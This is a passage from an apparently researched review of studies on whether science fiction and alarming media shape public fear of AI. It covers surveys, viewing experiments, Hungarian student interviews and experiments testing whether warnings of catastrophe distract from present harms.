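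Films did seem to matter for one group. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other people, and among the most devoted viewers, those who got the reminder were even more opposed. Young and Carpenter assigned the reminder at random, so it probably caused that extra opposition. But a result that appears in only a small part of a sample is more likely to be a fluke, so it needs to be repeated. The basic difference between fans and other people could have many causes, since people weren't randomly assigned to be fans.

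Young and Carpenter also let people explain their views in their own words. Few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical objections to letting machines decide whom to kill. Carpenter has separately interviewed the campaigners.

### Whether science fiction viewers are more afraid

In 2017, Liang and Lee used a nationally representative survey of 1,541 American adults to test whether science fiction fans are more afraid of AI. *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy*, a research review by Bo, Ma’rof and Zaremohzzabieh (2024), reports that about 26% of the respondents had a heightened fear of autonomous robots and AI. It also reports that people who watched more science fiction were more afraid, but the correlation was only 0.06, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

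How much science fiction respondents watched could account for about 0.4% of the differences in how much they feared AI, a figure found by squaring the correlation. Knowing someone's viewing habits would therefore barely help predict whether they feared AI. The result is statistically significant only because the sample was large.

The number of people counted as frightened also depends on where researchers set the threshold. Baylor University's *People Afraid of Robots* (2017) describes a study that seems to use the same 1,541 respondents. It classes more than a third of them as "technophobes", who fear robots, AI and new technology they don't understand. Technophobes were much more likely than others to fear losing their jobs to technology and to suffer from anxiety, so some people who fear AI may worry about many other things too.

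In a study first published in 2022, Nader and colleagues asked what people believed about AI instead of how much they feared it. Bo and colleagues report that, in this study, people who got information about AI from entertainment were 1.39 times more likely to believe that AI could take their jobs, and 1.39 times more likely to believe that it could carry out surveillance. The belief about surveillance is true, since police forces already use AI to recognise faces, so people in this group who hold it may just be better informed.

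In the same year, Brewer and colleagues found a relationship in the opposite direction from Liang and Lee's, with science fiction viewers more supportive of AI. Other researchers found something similar when they surveyed 1,015 American adults online in February 2024 about two technologies that don't exist yet, mind uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) and terraforming (changing another planet so that people could live there).

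Respondents rated their support from 0 to 4 and their science fiction viewing from 0 to 3. Each one-point increase in viewing was associated with 0.31 points more support for mind uploading and 0.16 points more for terraforming, after the researchers controlled for age, gender, education, religion and other differences. Frequent viewers also thought people were more likely to develop terraforming, but not mind uploading. Following science and technology news was associated with larger increases than watching science fiction.

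These results are odd if frightening stories simply make people afraid, because mind uploading often goes badly in fiction. The television series *Black Mirror*, for example, has shown copied people kept as virtual servants, and one whom visitors electrocute repeatedly. The researchers suggest that even a menacing story can demonstrate what a technology might do, and so create some enthusiasm for it. But they didn't ask which films and series people had watched, so the supporters of mind uploading may have seen the more cheerful ones.

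Bo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that negative portrayals significantly increase fear of AI. They acknowledge that the relationship is complicated and that most of the studies they reviewed had weak methods, but their review has further problems. They count nine studies in one place and eight in another. Several of these studies did not measure audiences. One is Cave and Dihal's survey of 300 works, and another is a philosophical book, although the reviewers say they excluded books. A third compares how Chinese and American newspapers covered AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go.

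The review also says that young people are particularly susceptible. It cites the newspaper comparison and a course that taught AI ethics through science fiction, but neither could show that older people are affected less. The review also misattributes Liang and Lee's figure of 26% to a 2011 article on the ethics of robotics by other people. None of the nine studies, as the review describes them, randomly assigned people to watch either a film about hostile AI or something else, so the review can't support a claim about what films cause.

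### What people had heard, expected and feared

The British survey by Cave and colleagues asked people which ideas about AI they had come across in the media or in conversation, rather than what they watched. Respondents also rated each of the eight hopes and fears on ten-point scales for how likely it was to come true and whether it made them concerned or excited. The researchers counted only the three points at each end of a scale, so the figures below leave out everyone who chose one of the middle four.

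| Idea | Had heard of it | Likely | Unlikely | Concerned | Excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | 55% | 35% | 12% | 51% | 8% |
| Ease | 53% | 48% | 5% | 13% | 29% |
| Uprising | 44% | 30% | 16% | 45% | 7% |
| Dominance | 30% | 42% | 7% | 34% | 17% |
| Alienation | 20% | 18% | 25% | 51% | 8% |
| Immortality | 19% | 19% | 28% | 21% | 25% |
| Gratification | 16% | 18% | 26% | 30% | 11% |
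| Inhumanity | 13% | 12% | 30% | 38% | 8% |

Obsolescence was the only idea that ranked near the top for knowledge, belief and concern alike. Between 33% and 40% of each age group expected it to affect them personally in their lifetime, compared with 20% to 23% for an uprising. Famous films don't readily explain this gap, since far more of them are about machines that revolt than about machines that make people unnecessary. News about automation and jobs is a more obvious explanation, although the statement about obsolescence covered relationships as well as work.

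Ideas that more people had heard of tended to be believed by more people. This could mean that hearing an idea makes it seem more likely, or that people talk more about ideas that are already plausible. For example, computers do make daily life easier, which is enough to explain why so many people had heard this and expected it to continue.

Respondents' concern about an idea had almost no relationship with how well known it was. Ease was nearly as familiar as obsolescence, and it worried 13%. Only 20% had heard of alienation, but it worried 51%, so at least 31% were concerned about an idea they didn't recall hearing before. The survey described it in one sentence, saying that people might come to prefer AI to human company. Apparently a short description can worry people about an idea they haven't seen in a film, though some respondents may have forgotten coming across it before.

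Before showing respondents any of the eight ideas, Cave and colleagues asked them to explain AI to a friend. Without being prompted, 7.7% expressed anxiety, and 36 answers were little more than a word such as "scary" or "creepy". Of the few respondents who named a film or series, six mentioned Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001), about a robot boy who wants his human mother to love him, and only two mentioned *The Terminator*. These numbers are far too small to show which films matter most.

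Later in the survey, 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Asked why, many blamed companies or politicians who never listen, or said that nobody can stop technology. These answers resemble the distrust that Hughes and Kitzinger heard in their focus groups. Such distrust gives people a reason to be concerned about AI that has nothing to do with robots in films.

### How people's choice of films clouds the surveys

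A small correlation like Liang and Lee's could appear even if films had no effect on how much people fear AI. Suppose that 200 people out of 1,000 fear AI for some unrelated reason, and that 58% of them like robot films, compared with 50% of the other 800. Of the 516 people who like robot films, 116 (22%) would be afraid of AI, compared with 84 (17%) of the remaining 484. The correlation would be about 0.06, which is what Liang and Lee found, but it would exist only because people who already feared AI were slightly more likely to like robot films.

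A selection effect can also hide a real influence. People who love technology probably watch more science fiction than people who find technology dull. If the films made these enthusiasts a little more nervous, many would still be more positive about AI than people who never watch them. A survey would then find, as Brewer and colleagues did, that viewers are more supportive of AI, even though the films had made them more nervous. So a weak or positive correlation between watching these films and supporting AI doesn't show that the films don't increase fear.

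Researchers try to deal with this by comparing people who are alike in other ways. In the survey about mind uploading, they adjusted for age, gender, income, politics, religion and total time spent watching films and television. But they did not adjust for how much people already liked technology, which is the difference most likely to matter. They acknowledge that attitudes could influence viewing, but doubt that many people have strong enough views on terraforming to choose films based on them. That is reasonable for terraforming, but a general love of gadgets and space travel could easily influence both which films people choose and how they answer the survey.

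Surveying the same people several times could show whether those who start watching more robot films later become more afraid of AI. Even then, an alarming news report might have caused both the viewing and the fear. Randomly assigning people to watch a film or not would avoid this problem, but very few researchers have tried it with a film about AI.

### Experiments in which researchers chose the story

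Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two full-length films. One group watched *Robot & Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief who is losing his memory befriends his robot carer. The other watched *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), which has no robots and follows journalists who meet a man who says he has built a time machine. The two groups found their films equally absorbing. Both answered questions about robots that care for old people, first immediately after the film and again online about 16 days later.

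The researchers expected *Robot & Frank* to make students more willing to use such a robot, for themselves in old age or for their relatives. On a five-point scale, the students who had seen it were only 0.16 points more willing, and 0.12 points two weeks later. Either difference could easily be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real effect. The result is compatible with anything from a fall of about a third of a point to a rise of about two-thirds.

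The film had a much larger effect on how clearly students could picture the technology. Those who had seen *Robot & Frank* scored one point higher on statements about, for example, whether they could name chores a robot could do for an old person. The difference was still 0.97 points two weeks later, so it wasn't just priming. Some of the effect is memory, since the film shows a robot doing chores. But the result fits the distinction between imagination and expectation well, because the students could picture care robots more clearly but showed no measurable change in whether they wanted one.

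Appel and colleagues are more positive about their results because they found a significant indirect effect. The film made the idea of a care robot clearer by 1.00 point. Each extra point of clarity was associated with 0.38 points more agreement that such robots fitted the student's own principles and feelings, and each point of that agreement with 0.79 points more willingness. Multiplying the three numbers gives an indirect increase in willingness of 0.30 points.

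Only the first of these steps was tested by random assignment. The other two are correlations among students, and students who already liked robots may have found them easier to picture. The total increase in willingness was only 0.16 points, so if the 0.30 figure is right, the film must also have reduced willingness in some other way. The researchers suggest that a clearer idea of a technology can put people off as well as attract them. That is plausible, and it means that even a friendly film may not make people want the machine.

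Other experiments that Appel and colleagues describe suggest that the kind of story matters. In one, people who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it. In another, Rapp and colleagues gave people information in either an ordinary story or a fantastic one. People later used information from both kinds of story to answer questions about the real world, but relied less on the fantastic one. A near-future film such as *Her* might therefore influence beliefs more than a film about an interstellar war, although the experiment didn't test either kind of film.

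Researchers have to look outside AI for evidence about the effects of grim stories. The political scientists Jones and Paris ran three experiments on dystopian fiction, reported in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018).

They consistently found that dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violent action. They found no sign of the effects that critics of the genre usually expect, which are less trust in politics and less belief among people that they can influence it.

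These experiments show that fiction can change political judgements, at least soon after people have read or watched it. They don't show that a film about Skynet would make anyone more afraid of AI, because Jones and Paris didn't measure fear of a technology. Their results also suggest that a study of such films should measure more than one attitude. If they had asked only about trust, they would have concluded that dystopian fiction has no effect. A film about a machine takeover might likewise change which actions people think are justified to prevent one, without changing how likely they think it is.

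### Warnings and arguments without a film

Researchers have tested more directly how other material affects attitudes to AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) questioned American volunteers before and after they read several pages of articles. Most of the 815 people in the final sample read neutral explanations of AI. Some explanations used human terms, for instance saying that nobody understands how AI models "think", and others avoided them. The wording had little or no effect on people's views.

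A separate group of 97 people read real articles about catastrophic risks from AI, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Their opinions of AI's effect on society became more negative (Bayes factor about 147,000), and their confidence that safety testing works fell (Bayes factor about 37). The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the answers would be if opinions had changed than if they had not. The results on whether humans might lose control of AI were inconclusive.

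The change in opinion about society is the more reliable finding because people answered the same question before and after reading. For safety testing and loss of control, the researchers used different questions before and after, which may explain some of the change, or the lack of it. They also judged the effect of the alarming articles by comparing the 97 readers' answers with their own earlier ones, rather than with those of the 718 people who had read neutral texts. Still, at most an hour of reading alarming articles was enough to worsen people's general view of AI, while language that merely made AI sound human was not. This suggests that a text's claims matter more than whether it makes the machine sound like a person, though reading a few pages is a poor test of how a lifetime of stories about talking robots affects people.

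In March 2026, Nate Soares tried to persuade an audience at Harvard with a 13-minute talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A moderator, Greg Kestin, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) covers the 89 people who answered surveys both before and after the event, about half of those who came. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if nobody restrained AI companies rose from 50% to 70%.

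The median overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and the median answer rose by one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

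This audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title, and its estimates were already very high compared with the median of 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in a 2023 survey. People who have just listened to a speaker may also want to agree with him, even anonymously, and Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the paper. Nobody surveyed a similar audience after a different talk. The event shows that an argument can shift the views of some interested newcomers on the day they hear it, but not whether they still agreed a month later.

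Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, studied something closer to fiction, an AI system they built to help people write a story about their own lives after a disaster or change of policy. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. In another, with 894 people, it was about a cyberattack on satellites. Some participants instead read a ready-made story on the same subject, and others used the system to write about something unrelated.

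The researchers measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. Writing a personal story made the risk feel closer by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations compared with reading the ready-made one, and by 0.80 and 0.90 compared with unrelated writing. The effects on policy opinions were much less consistent. Compared with unrelated writing, opinions changed by 0.67 standard deviations on satellites but by only 0.10 on science funding, which could be chance. The effects tended to be larger for people who knew little about the subject.

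The ready-made stories are more like films, since they are the same for everyone. Subtracting one comparison from the other suggests that, compared with unrelated writing, these stories made the risks feel closer by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations but changed opinions on government policy by little more than 0.1 in either experiment. Neither experiment concerned AI risk. Most people have fewer settled opinions about AI risk than about science funding, so stories about it could have a larger effect on opinions about policy.

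### Whether concern followed the films or the technology

Polls that repeat the same questions over several years can show whether attitudes changed after a film or new technology appeared. In *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, Gnambs and Appel compared three rounds of polls conducted across 27 European Union countries between 2012 and 2017, with 80,396 respondents. Attitudes to robots became more negative over that period. *Her* and *Ex Machina* came out during those years, but prominent forecasts also warned that automation would destroy jobs, and companies began testing self-driving cars on public roads. Three rounds of polling can't separate the effects of the films from those of the other events.

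Americans were also uneasy before chatbots became popular. For *Automation in Everyday Life* (2017), Pew Research Center surveyed 4,135 adults, many of whom expected robots to take over entire categories of jobs in their lifetimes. Respondents expressed more worry than enthusiasm about such developments, according to the trade magazine ISHN's account of the survey, *Automation in everyday life*.

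The centre later began asking Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then rose to 52% by August 2023 and was still about 50% in 2025. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and GPT-4, the open letter calling for a pause, and constant news coverage followed in the next few months.

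Films are a poor explanation for this pattern. New films about AI come out every year, yet concern didn't change between 2021 and 2022. *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* was in cinemas during the centre's August 2023 poll, so it may have added to concern, but ChatGPT reached far more people and had been in the news for months. Maynard found that the share of AI films that are dystopian had fallen over the longer term, which is hard to reconcile with films driving a rise in concern.

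Advances in the technology don't fully explain changes in concern either, since AI improved greatly between 2023 and 2025 while the share of concerned people hardly changed. Perhaps concern rises when people first notice AI, and later improvements affect them less. The question was also about AI in daily life, so someone worried about losing a job or about fake photographs would give the same answer as someone worried about extinction. Polls on loss of control taken just before and just after the attack on Hugging Face would be a better test, since that event has a precise date and closely resembles the plot of a film.

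Fiction may still have shaped how people reacted to the news. Someone who had seen *The Terminator* might have found ChatGPT more alarming than someone who hadn't, but national averages would not show the difference. To find it, pollsters would have needed to ask people before ChatGPT came out what they had watched, then question the same people again afterward.

### The missing experiment

The most useful experiment would randomly assign people to watch a film about hostile AI, then measure their fear of AI immediately and again months later. None of the experiments described here did this. Young and Carpenter only reminded people of films, Appel and colleagues showed a friendly robot, and Jones and Paris studied a different outcome.

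Such an experiment would need far more people than the 56 students who took part in Appel's. As a rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting an effect requires about 16/d² people per group, where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.2 therefore requires 400 people per group, and an effect of 0.1 requires 1,600. With 28 people per group, an experiment can reliably detect only effects of about 0.75 or larger, which would be very large for a single film.

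One group could watch *The Terminator* or another film about a machine revolt, and a second could watch a film such as *WALL-E*, in which machines look after people too well. A third could watch an equally exciting thriller without any AI, to show how much of the change comes from watching a tense film. A fourth could watch a documentary that argues that AI poses risks, to show whether a story adds anything to an argument. Each group should see several films, because otherwise a result might come from something particular to one film, such as a good actor, rather than from the type of story.

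The researchers should ask about AI some weeks before the viewing, among many questions on other subjects, so that participants don't guess the purpose. After the viewing, they should first ask people to describe in their own words how AI might go wrong, so that the survey's wording doesn't influence their answers. They should then ask how likely people think an AI takeover is, how much it worries them, and what they want governments to do, since Ashkinaze's results suggest that these can change independently. They should also ask about present harms such as biased software, as Hoes and Gilardi did after showing people headlines about catastrophe.

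With four groups of 1,600, the experiment would need 6,400 people to watch a whole film and answer several surveys, plus more to replace those who drop out. That is expensive but possible, since Ashkinaze and colleagues recruited almost 2,000 people for a shorter task. Researchers could save money by using clips, but a clip of a robot attack leaves out the parts of a film that make people care about the characters.

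Most participants would already have seen dozens of robot films, so the researchers should record how many each person has seen and look separately at people who have seen very few. Such people would be easier to find among children than among American adults. Researchers could follow the children for years as they watched more of these films, but parents and friends would then choose the films, which would bring back the selection effect.

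## Evidence on what people can imagine and which risks they attend to

*Robot & Frank* changed what students could imagine but did not measurably change what they wanted. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) looked for the same difference between imagination and expectation in long interviews with 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23 in Budapest.

The researchers held 30 interviews between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and 30 more between October 2024 and February 2025. They excluded IT workers and students of science, engineering and mathematics because they wanted people without expert knowledge. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction.

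The interviewers asked the students to imagine a good and a bad future with AI and robots, 50 to 100 years ahead, however unlikely. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the students expected to happen.

### Disasters with a plot

Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted. For many, the first image of a bad future came from *The Terminator*, and others mentioned *The Matrix* or *Black Mirror*. They described robot dictatorships and civil wars between people and machines. About a third used a film as shorthand without explaining further. One student's whole answer was "Like the Matrix!" Another feared a comfortable obsolescence like that in *WALL-E*, in which people would have nothing useful to do and would sit at home all day.

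Eight students said that science fiction hadn't influenced them, but seven of them had brought it up unprompted. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people who feel unaffected may still draw on it. That is plausible, though someone can mention *The Terminator* as an example of what won't happen. A similar share of the other students mentioned science fiction (43 of 52), so we can learn little about how much students used these stories from whether they felt influenced by them.

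Hardly anyone mentioned fiction in the British survey by Cave and colleagues, but respondents were writing a short explanation of what AI is. The Budapest students talked for 30 to 60 minutes, much of it about the distant future. People may turn to films mainly when they have to describe something that doesn't exist yet.

Some students knew the plots without having seen the films. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one said. Another had picked up the idea of a machine takeover from other people and from jokes on the internet. If people who watch little science fiction know the story as well as people who watch a lot, surveys that compare the two groups will understate whatever influence it has.

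### Good futures with better appliances

The students found it much harder to describe a good future. They hoped for better health care and education, or for machines to take over dangerous work, but most said little about how this would happen. The most common theme by far was what Cave and Dihal call ease, such as smart homes, robot vacuum cleaners, and robots that cook and wash the dishes. *Az AI-katasztrófáról kész történeteink vannak, de a pozitív jövőt nehezen tudjuk elképzelni*, the researchers' own account of the work in Hungarian, published in Qubit, adds that students rarely imagined much change in ownership, power or inequality.

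Vicsek and Pinter found only a few references to hopeful science fiction (*Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*), and even these are mixed examples. In *Elysium* (2013), machines can cure any disease, but only for the rich, who live on a space station. Some students borrowed the pleasant opening of a film, before things go wrong.

Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the *AI futures imagination gap*. People can picture a bad future with AI in detail and tell it as a story, but they can't do the same for a good one. They think popular culture, especially science fiction, supplies plots, turning points and characters for a disaster but very little for a good future, so the students lacked material rather than hope. A few students said they wanted more stories about futures worth aiming for.

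More than half of the students agreed that the bad future was easier to imagine. A smaller number said the good one was easier, sometimes because they wanted it to happen. The researchers suspect some wishful thinking, since people who say something is easy to imagine don't always describe it in much detail.

The interviews are good evidence that the gap existed among these students, but weaker evidence about its cause. Vicsek and Pinter define the gap as arising from the circulation of dystopian stories. But a good future may be harder to describe than a bad one, whatever people have read or watched. A disaster needs only one thing to go badly wrong, while a good society has to work in many ways at once, and people disagree about what it should be like.

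A similar difference appears in writing that has little to do with AI. For *Instant Futures*, Kloetzer and Kloetzer (2025) asked 88 Swiss students to choose a place they knew and describe it 30 years from now, first in a future they wouldn't want and then in one they would. The students had ten minutes for each. Almost 80% of the undesirable futures contained recognisable elements of science fiction, compared with 20% of the desirable ones. More than half of the desirable futures looked like the past, often the student's own childhood. In a quarter of them, the world's problems had gone away without a convincing explanation.

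These students had chosen a course in environmental psychology, and their teachers presented the task as science fiction writing. Only 13 of the 88 undesirable futures were mainly about machines, androids or intelligent computers. The largest group described a dead, polluted landscape, which Kloetzer and Kloetzer labelled the "*Wall-E* trope", although a student could just as easily have got that picture from the news. The exercise suggests that the gap isn't limited to AI or Hungary, but it can't show that films cause the gap.

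The *Robot & Frank* experiment is better evidence about cause, because participants were randomly assigned to see the film. But the Budapest students could already describe that kind of good future, in which a robot does the chores. The experiment doesn't answer the harder question of whether a story could make a whole society easier to picture.

Vicsek and Pinter recommend *backcasting*, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and then works backwards to the steps that would lead there. The Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest similarly required a timeline. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2024), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, also conclude that important stories about AI are missing, but they mainly want realistic ones, whereas Vicsek and Pinter want more ambitious ones. Their interviews support this, since the students had already thought of realistic changes such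 as a slightly smarter home. Vicsek and Pinter also warn that hopeful visions can become advertising for technology companies, so groups with little power need a say in them.

### Dangers a century away

Most students did not expect the futures they had vividly described to come true. Six considered science fiction entirely unrealistic and two considered it highly realistic. Students typically thought that films start from a real problem and exaggerate it enormously, and several explained that a film needs conflict to attract an audience. They thought a future with helpful household robots was more achievable than either extreme.

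The students typically placed the worst scenarios 100 to 200 years away, though Vicsek and Pinter don't give a count. They call this *temporal distancing*, and they worry about it because people tend to do less about a threat that seems far off. A student who expects machines to take over in 2150 can find that believable and still see no reason to care about this year's AI policy. Fiction might therefore help people picture a danger without making it seem urgent to them.

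The interviews can't show that the films made students think the danger was so distant. Students may have based this view on what AI could do at the time, and some said that its rapid progress had made science fiction more believable. People elsewhere may expect the danger sooner. In the British survey, at least a fifth of each age group expected an uprising in their lifetime.

Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film, as the City AM columnist did with Bostrom's argument. They offer this as an implication of their results but didn't test it.

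A few of the 60 students had reacted against the films. They found the portrayal of AI so relentlessly negative that they became more positive about it, which the researchers call a boomerang effect. If many people react this way, films could change a lot of minds and a survey could still find almost no average effect, because increases in fear would offset decreases. There were too few such cases to estimate how common the reaction is.

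### Students who had used ChatGPT

In the earlier interviews, many students had never used an advanced AI system. Several mentioned Siri, Apple's voice assistant, but didn't think it counted as AI. Films were often their main source of ideas about how the technology would develop.

By 2024–25, many students had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they relied less on science fiction. They talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Students in 2021–22 had often assumed that AI wouldn't be able to produce real art for the foreseeable future, if ever. Three years later that assumption had mostly disappeared, and some students worried that AI was already moving into the arts.

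After using a chatbot, some students thought the films might have a point, since it could already talk so fluently, while others thought the experience showed how much the films exaggerated. Using one also did little to close the imagination gap, since most of the good futures students imagined were still a more convenient version of the present. The researchers write in Qubit that using a chatbot can show people what it can do, but not which social goals it should serve.

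Vicsek and Pinter spoke to different students each time, and AI was heavily covered in the news between the interviews, so they can't separate the effect of using AI from the effect of reading about it. The sample is also small, and all the students were young, educated and living in a capital city. Liang and Lee's American survey suggests such people may fear AI less than others do. Hungarian popular culture is full of Hollywood films, and no student mentioned any local science fiction. The interviews show how some people reason about AI, but the proportions could be quite different elsewhere.

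### Whether warnings of catastrophe crowd out present harms

Vicsek and Pinter suspect that dramatic, distant dangers had drawn the students' attention away from nearer ones, especially before ChatGPT. In Bory and colleagues' terms, the students' bad futures were strong narratives and their good ones were weak. Some of the experts Chubb and colleagues interviewed shared Vicsek and Pinter's worry. One said Tegmark and Bostrom had made superintelligence very easy to talk about, which doesn't mean it is the greatest risk.

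Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this idea directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

They randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. The second saw headlines about AI's present harms, the third saw headlines about its benefits, and the fourth saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

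Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The warnings of catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the warnings also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings differed from those of people who saw no headlines.

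| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

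A small p-value means chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by accident. Only the first result in the table is clearly more than chance. Reading about catastrophe made those people think AI was more capable of causing present harms too.

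The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which has a p-value just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Taken alone, this fall would be some evidence of distraction. But the rating rose slightly in the third experiment, which the researchers designed partly to repeat the earlier ones with more people. The rise has an unadjusted p-value of 0.45, which implies a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The third experiment could therefore have missed a small distraction effect, but probably not one as large as the second suggested.

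All four groups considered present harms more likely than catastrophe, whatever they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if they took catastrophe literally, so the ten-point scale may not have captured how bad they thought a catastrophe would be.

The main limitation is that the participants read news, not fiction. They saw five headlines, which have no characters or plot and take very little time to read. They also gave their ratings in the same survey, so the experiments did not test the effect of months of alarming coverage. Hoes was suitably careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

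The result impressed at least one former supporter of the distraction argument, Arvind Narayanan. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post on the experiments, quotes him admitting he had been wrong, though he says he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. The post argues that hearing about a new way in which AI is dangerous seldom makes its other dangers seem smaller. A reader replied that present harms might still draw concern away from catastrophe. Anyone could check this with Hoes and Gilardi's published data, which include a group who read only about present harms.

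### Whether the results conflict

The two sets of results are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest, because the studies measured different things. Hoes and Gilardi named each harm and asked people to rate it, so someone who would never have thought of biased software could still give it a high rating. Vicsek and Pinter listened to what students brought up unprompted. A story could therefore leave a person's ratings unchanged and still determine which danger they think of first.

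Research on other threats supports this distinction. Psychologists have proposed that people have a *finite pool of worry*, so that worrying more about one thing means worrying less about another. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) tested this in the United States, Italy and China during the Covid-19 pandemic. As the pandemic took up more of people's attention, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues) reports surveys of the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, which likewise found little sign that concern about the climate had fallen. If AI is similar, a frightening film could take up attention without reducing concern, and both research teams could be right.

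But Vicsek and Pinter haven't shown that fiction took up the students' attention. They asked for a very negative future several decades ahead, which people are more likely to fill with wars and dictatorships than with a bank's faulty loan software. Students in 2021–22 may also have said little about present harms because they had hardly encountered any. Students in 2024–25 raised such harms more often, although *The Terminator* was as famous as ever. So the films at least don't stop people from noticing nearer problems once they have some experience of them.

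The results would conflict only if Vicsek and Pinter claimed that hearing about catastrophe makes people care less about present harms. The experiments are fairly strong evidence against that claim, at least for the immediate effect of a few news items. The interviews don't support it either, because the researchers never compared students who had these stories in mind with students who didn't.

American polls from 2026 also suggest that people can worry about jobs and human survival at the same time. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that in March, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, 14 points more than a year earlier. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in the autumn, after heavy news coverage of AI threatening humanity, 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival,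 though people were more worried about humans using AI to harm others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same order in a separate September poll, and concern about jobs was still widespread. People who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people had a fixed supply of worry. Polls can't show how concerned people would have been without the warnings.

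Campaigners may get more attention by talking about nearer harms than about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction haven't led to lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger with their own lives. They report that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. Some of them work for an advocacy foundation, and they are interested in what mobilises people, which isn't necessarily what poses the greatest danger.

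Although people can worry about two risks at once, diversion could still happen among those who decide what to fund and regulate, because staff time spent on one risk can't be spent on the other. Vicsek and Pinter write in Qubit that present and future dangers don't exclude each other, and that the real question is how to divide attention, research money and regulatory capacity between them. Narayanan believes diversion hasn't happened at this level either. He says that since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, campaigners on present harms and campaigners on catastrophe have often benefited from each other's work, though they are generally unwilling to cooperate.

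## Evidence on researchers, companies and governments

National surveys include very few people who build AI systems, run AI companies or regulate them, so the evidence about these people comes from interviews and the historical record. Few of the famous cases in which a story is said to have influenced a decision give much reason to think that anyone would have decided differently, or later, without the story.

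### What AI researchers read

For *What AI researchers read* (2022), Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard interviewed 20 AI researchers in Britain about what they read in their spare time. They found that literature played a part in what the researchers work on, their choice of career, the formation of a research community, how they explain their work, how they think about ethics, and how they picture the societies their research might produce.

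Dillon (2022), in *Tell me what you read (or watch)*, gives examples of how fiction has influenced researchers. A researcher on network technology said that Gibson's *Neuromancer* had made his team think about a cooler interface, though it hadn't given them their ideas. Another, who works on computers that respond to emotion, said Agatha Christie's detective stories had improved her understanding of human behaviour. A third named Asimov's robot stories as a key reason for wanting to become a robotics expert, a real-life Susan Calvin. One British research centre has named two communal areas after Asimov and Banks, and a researcher there took this as a sign that she ought to read them.

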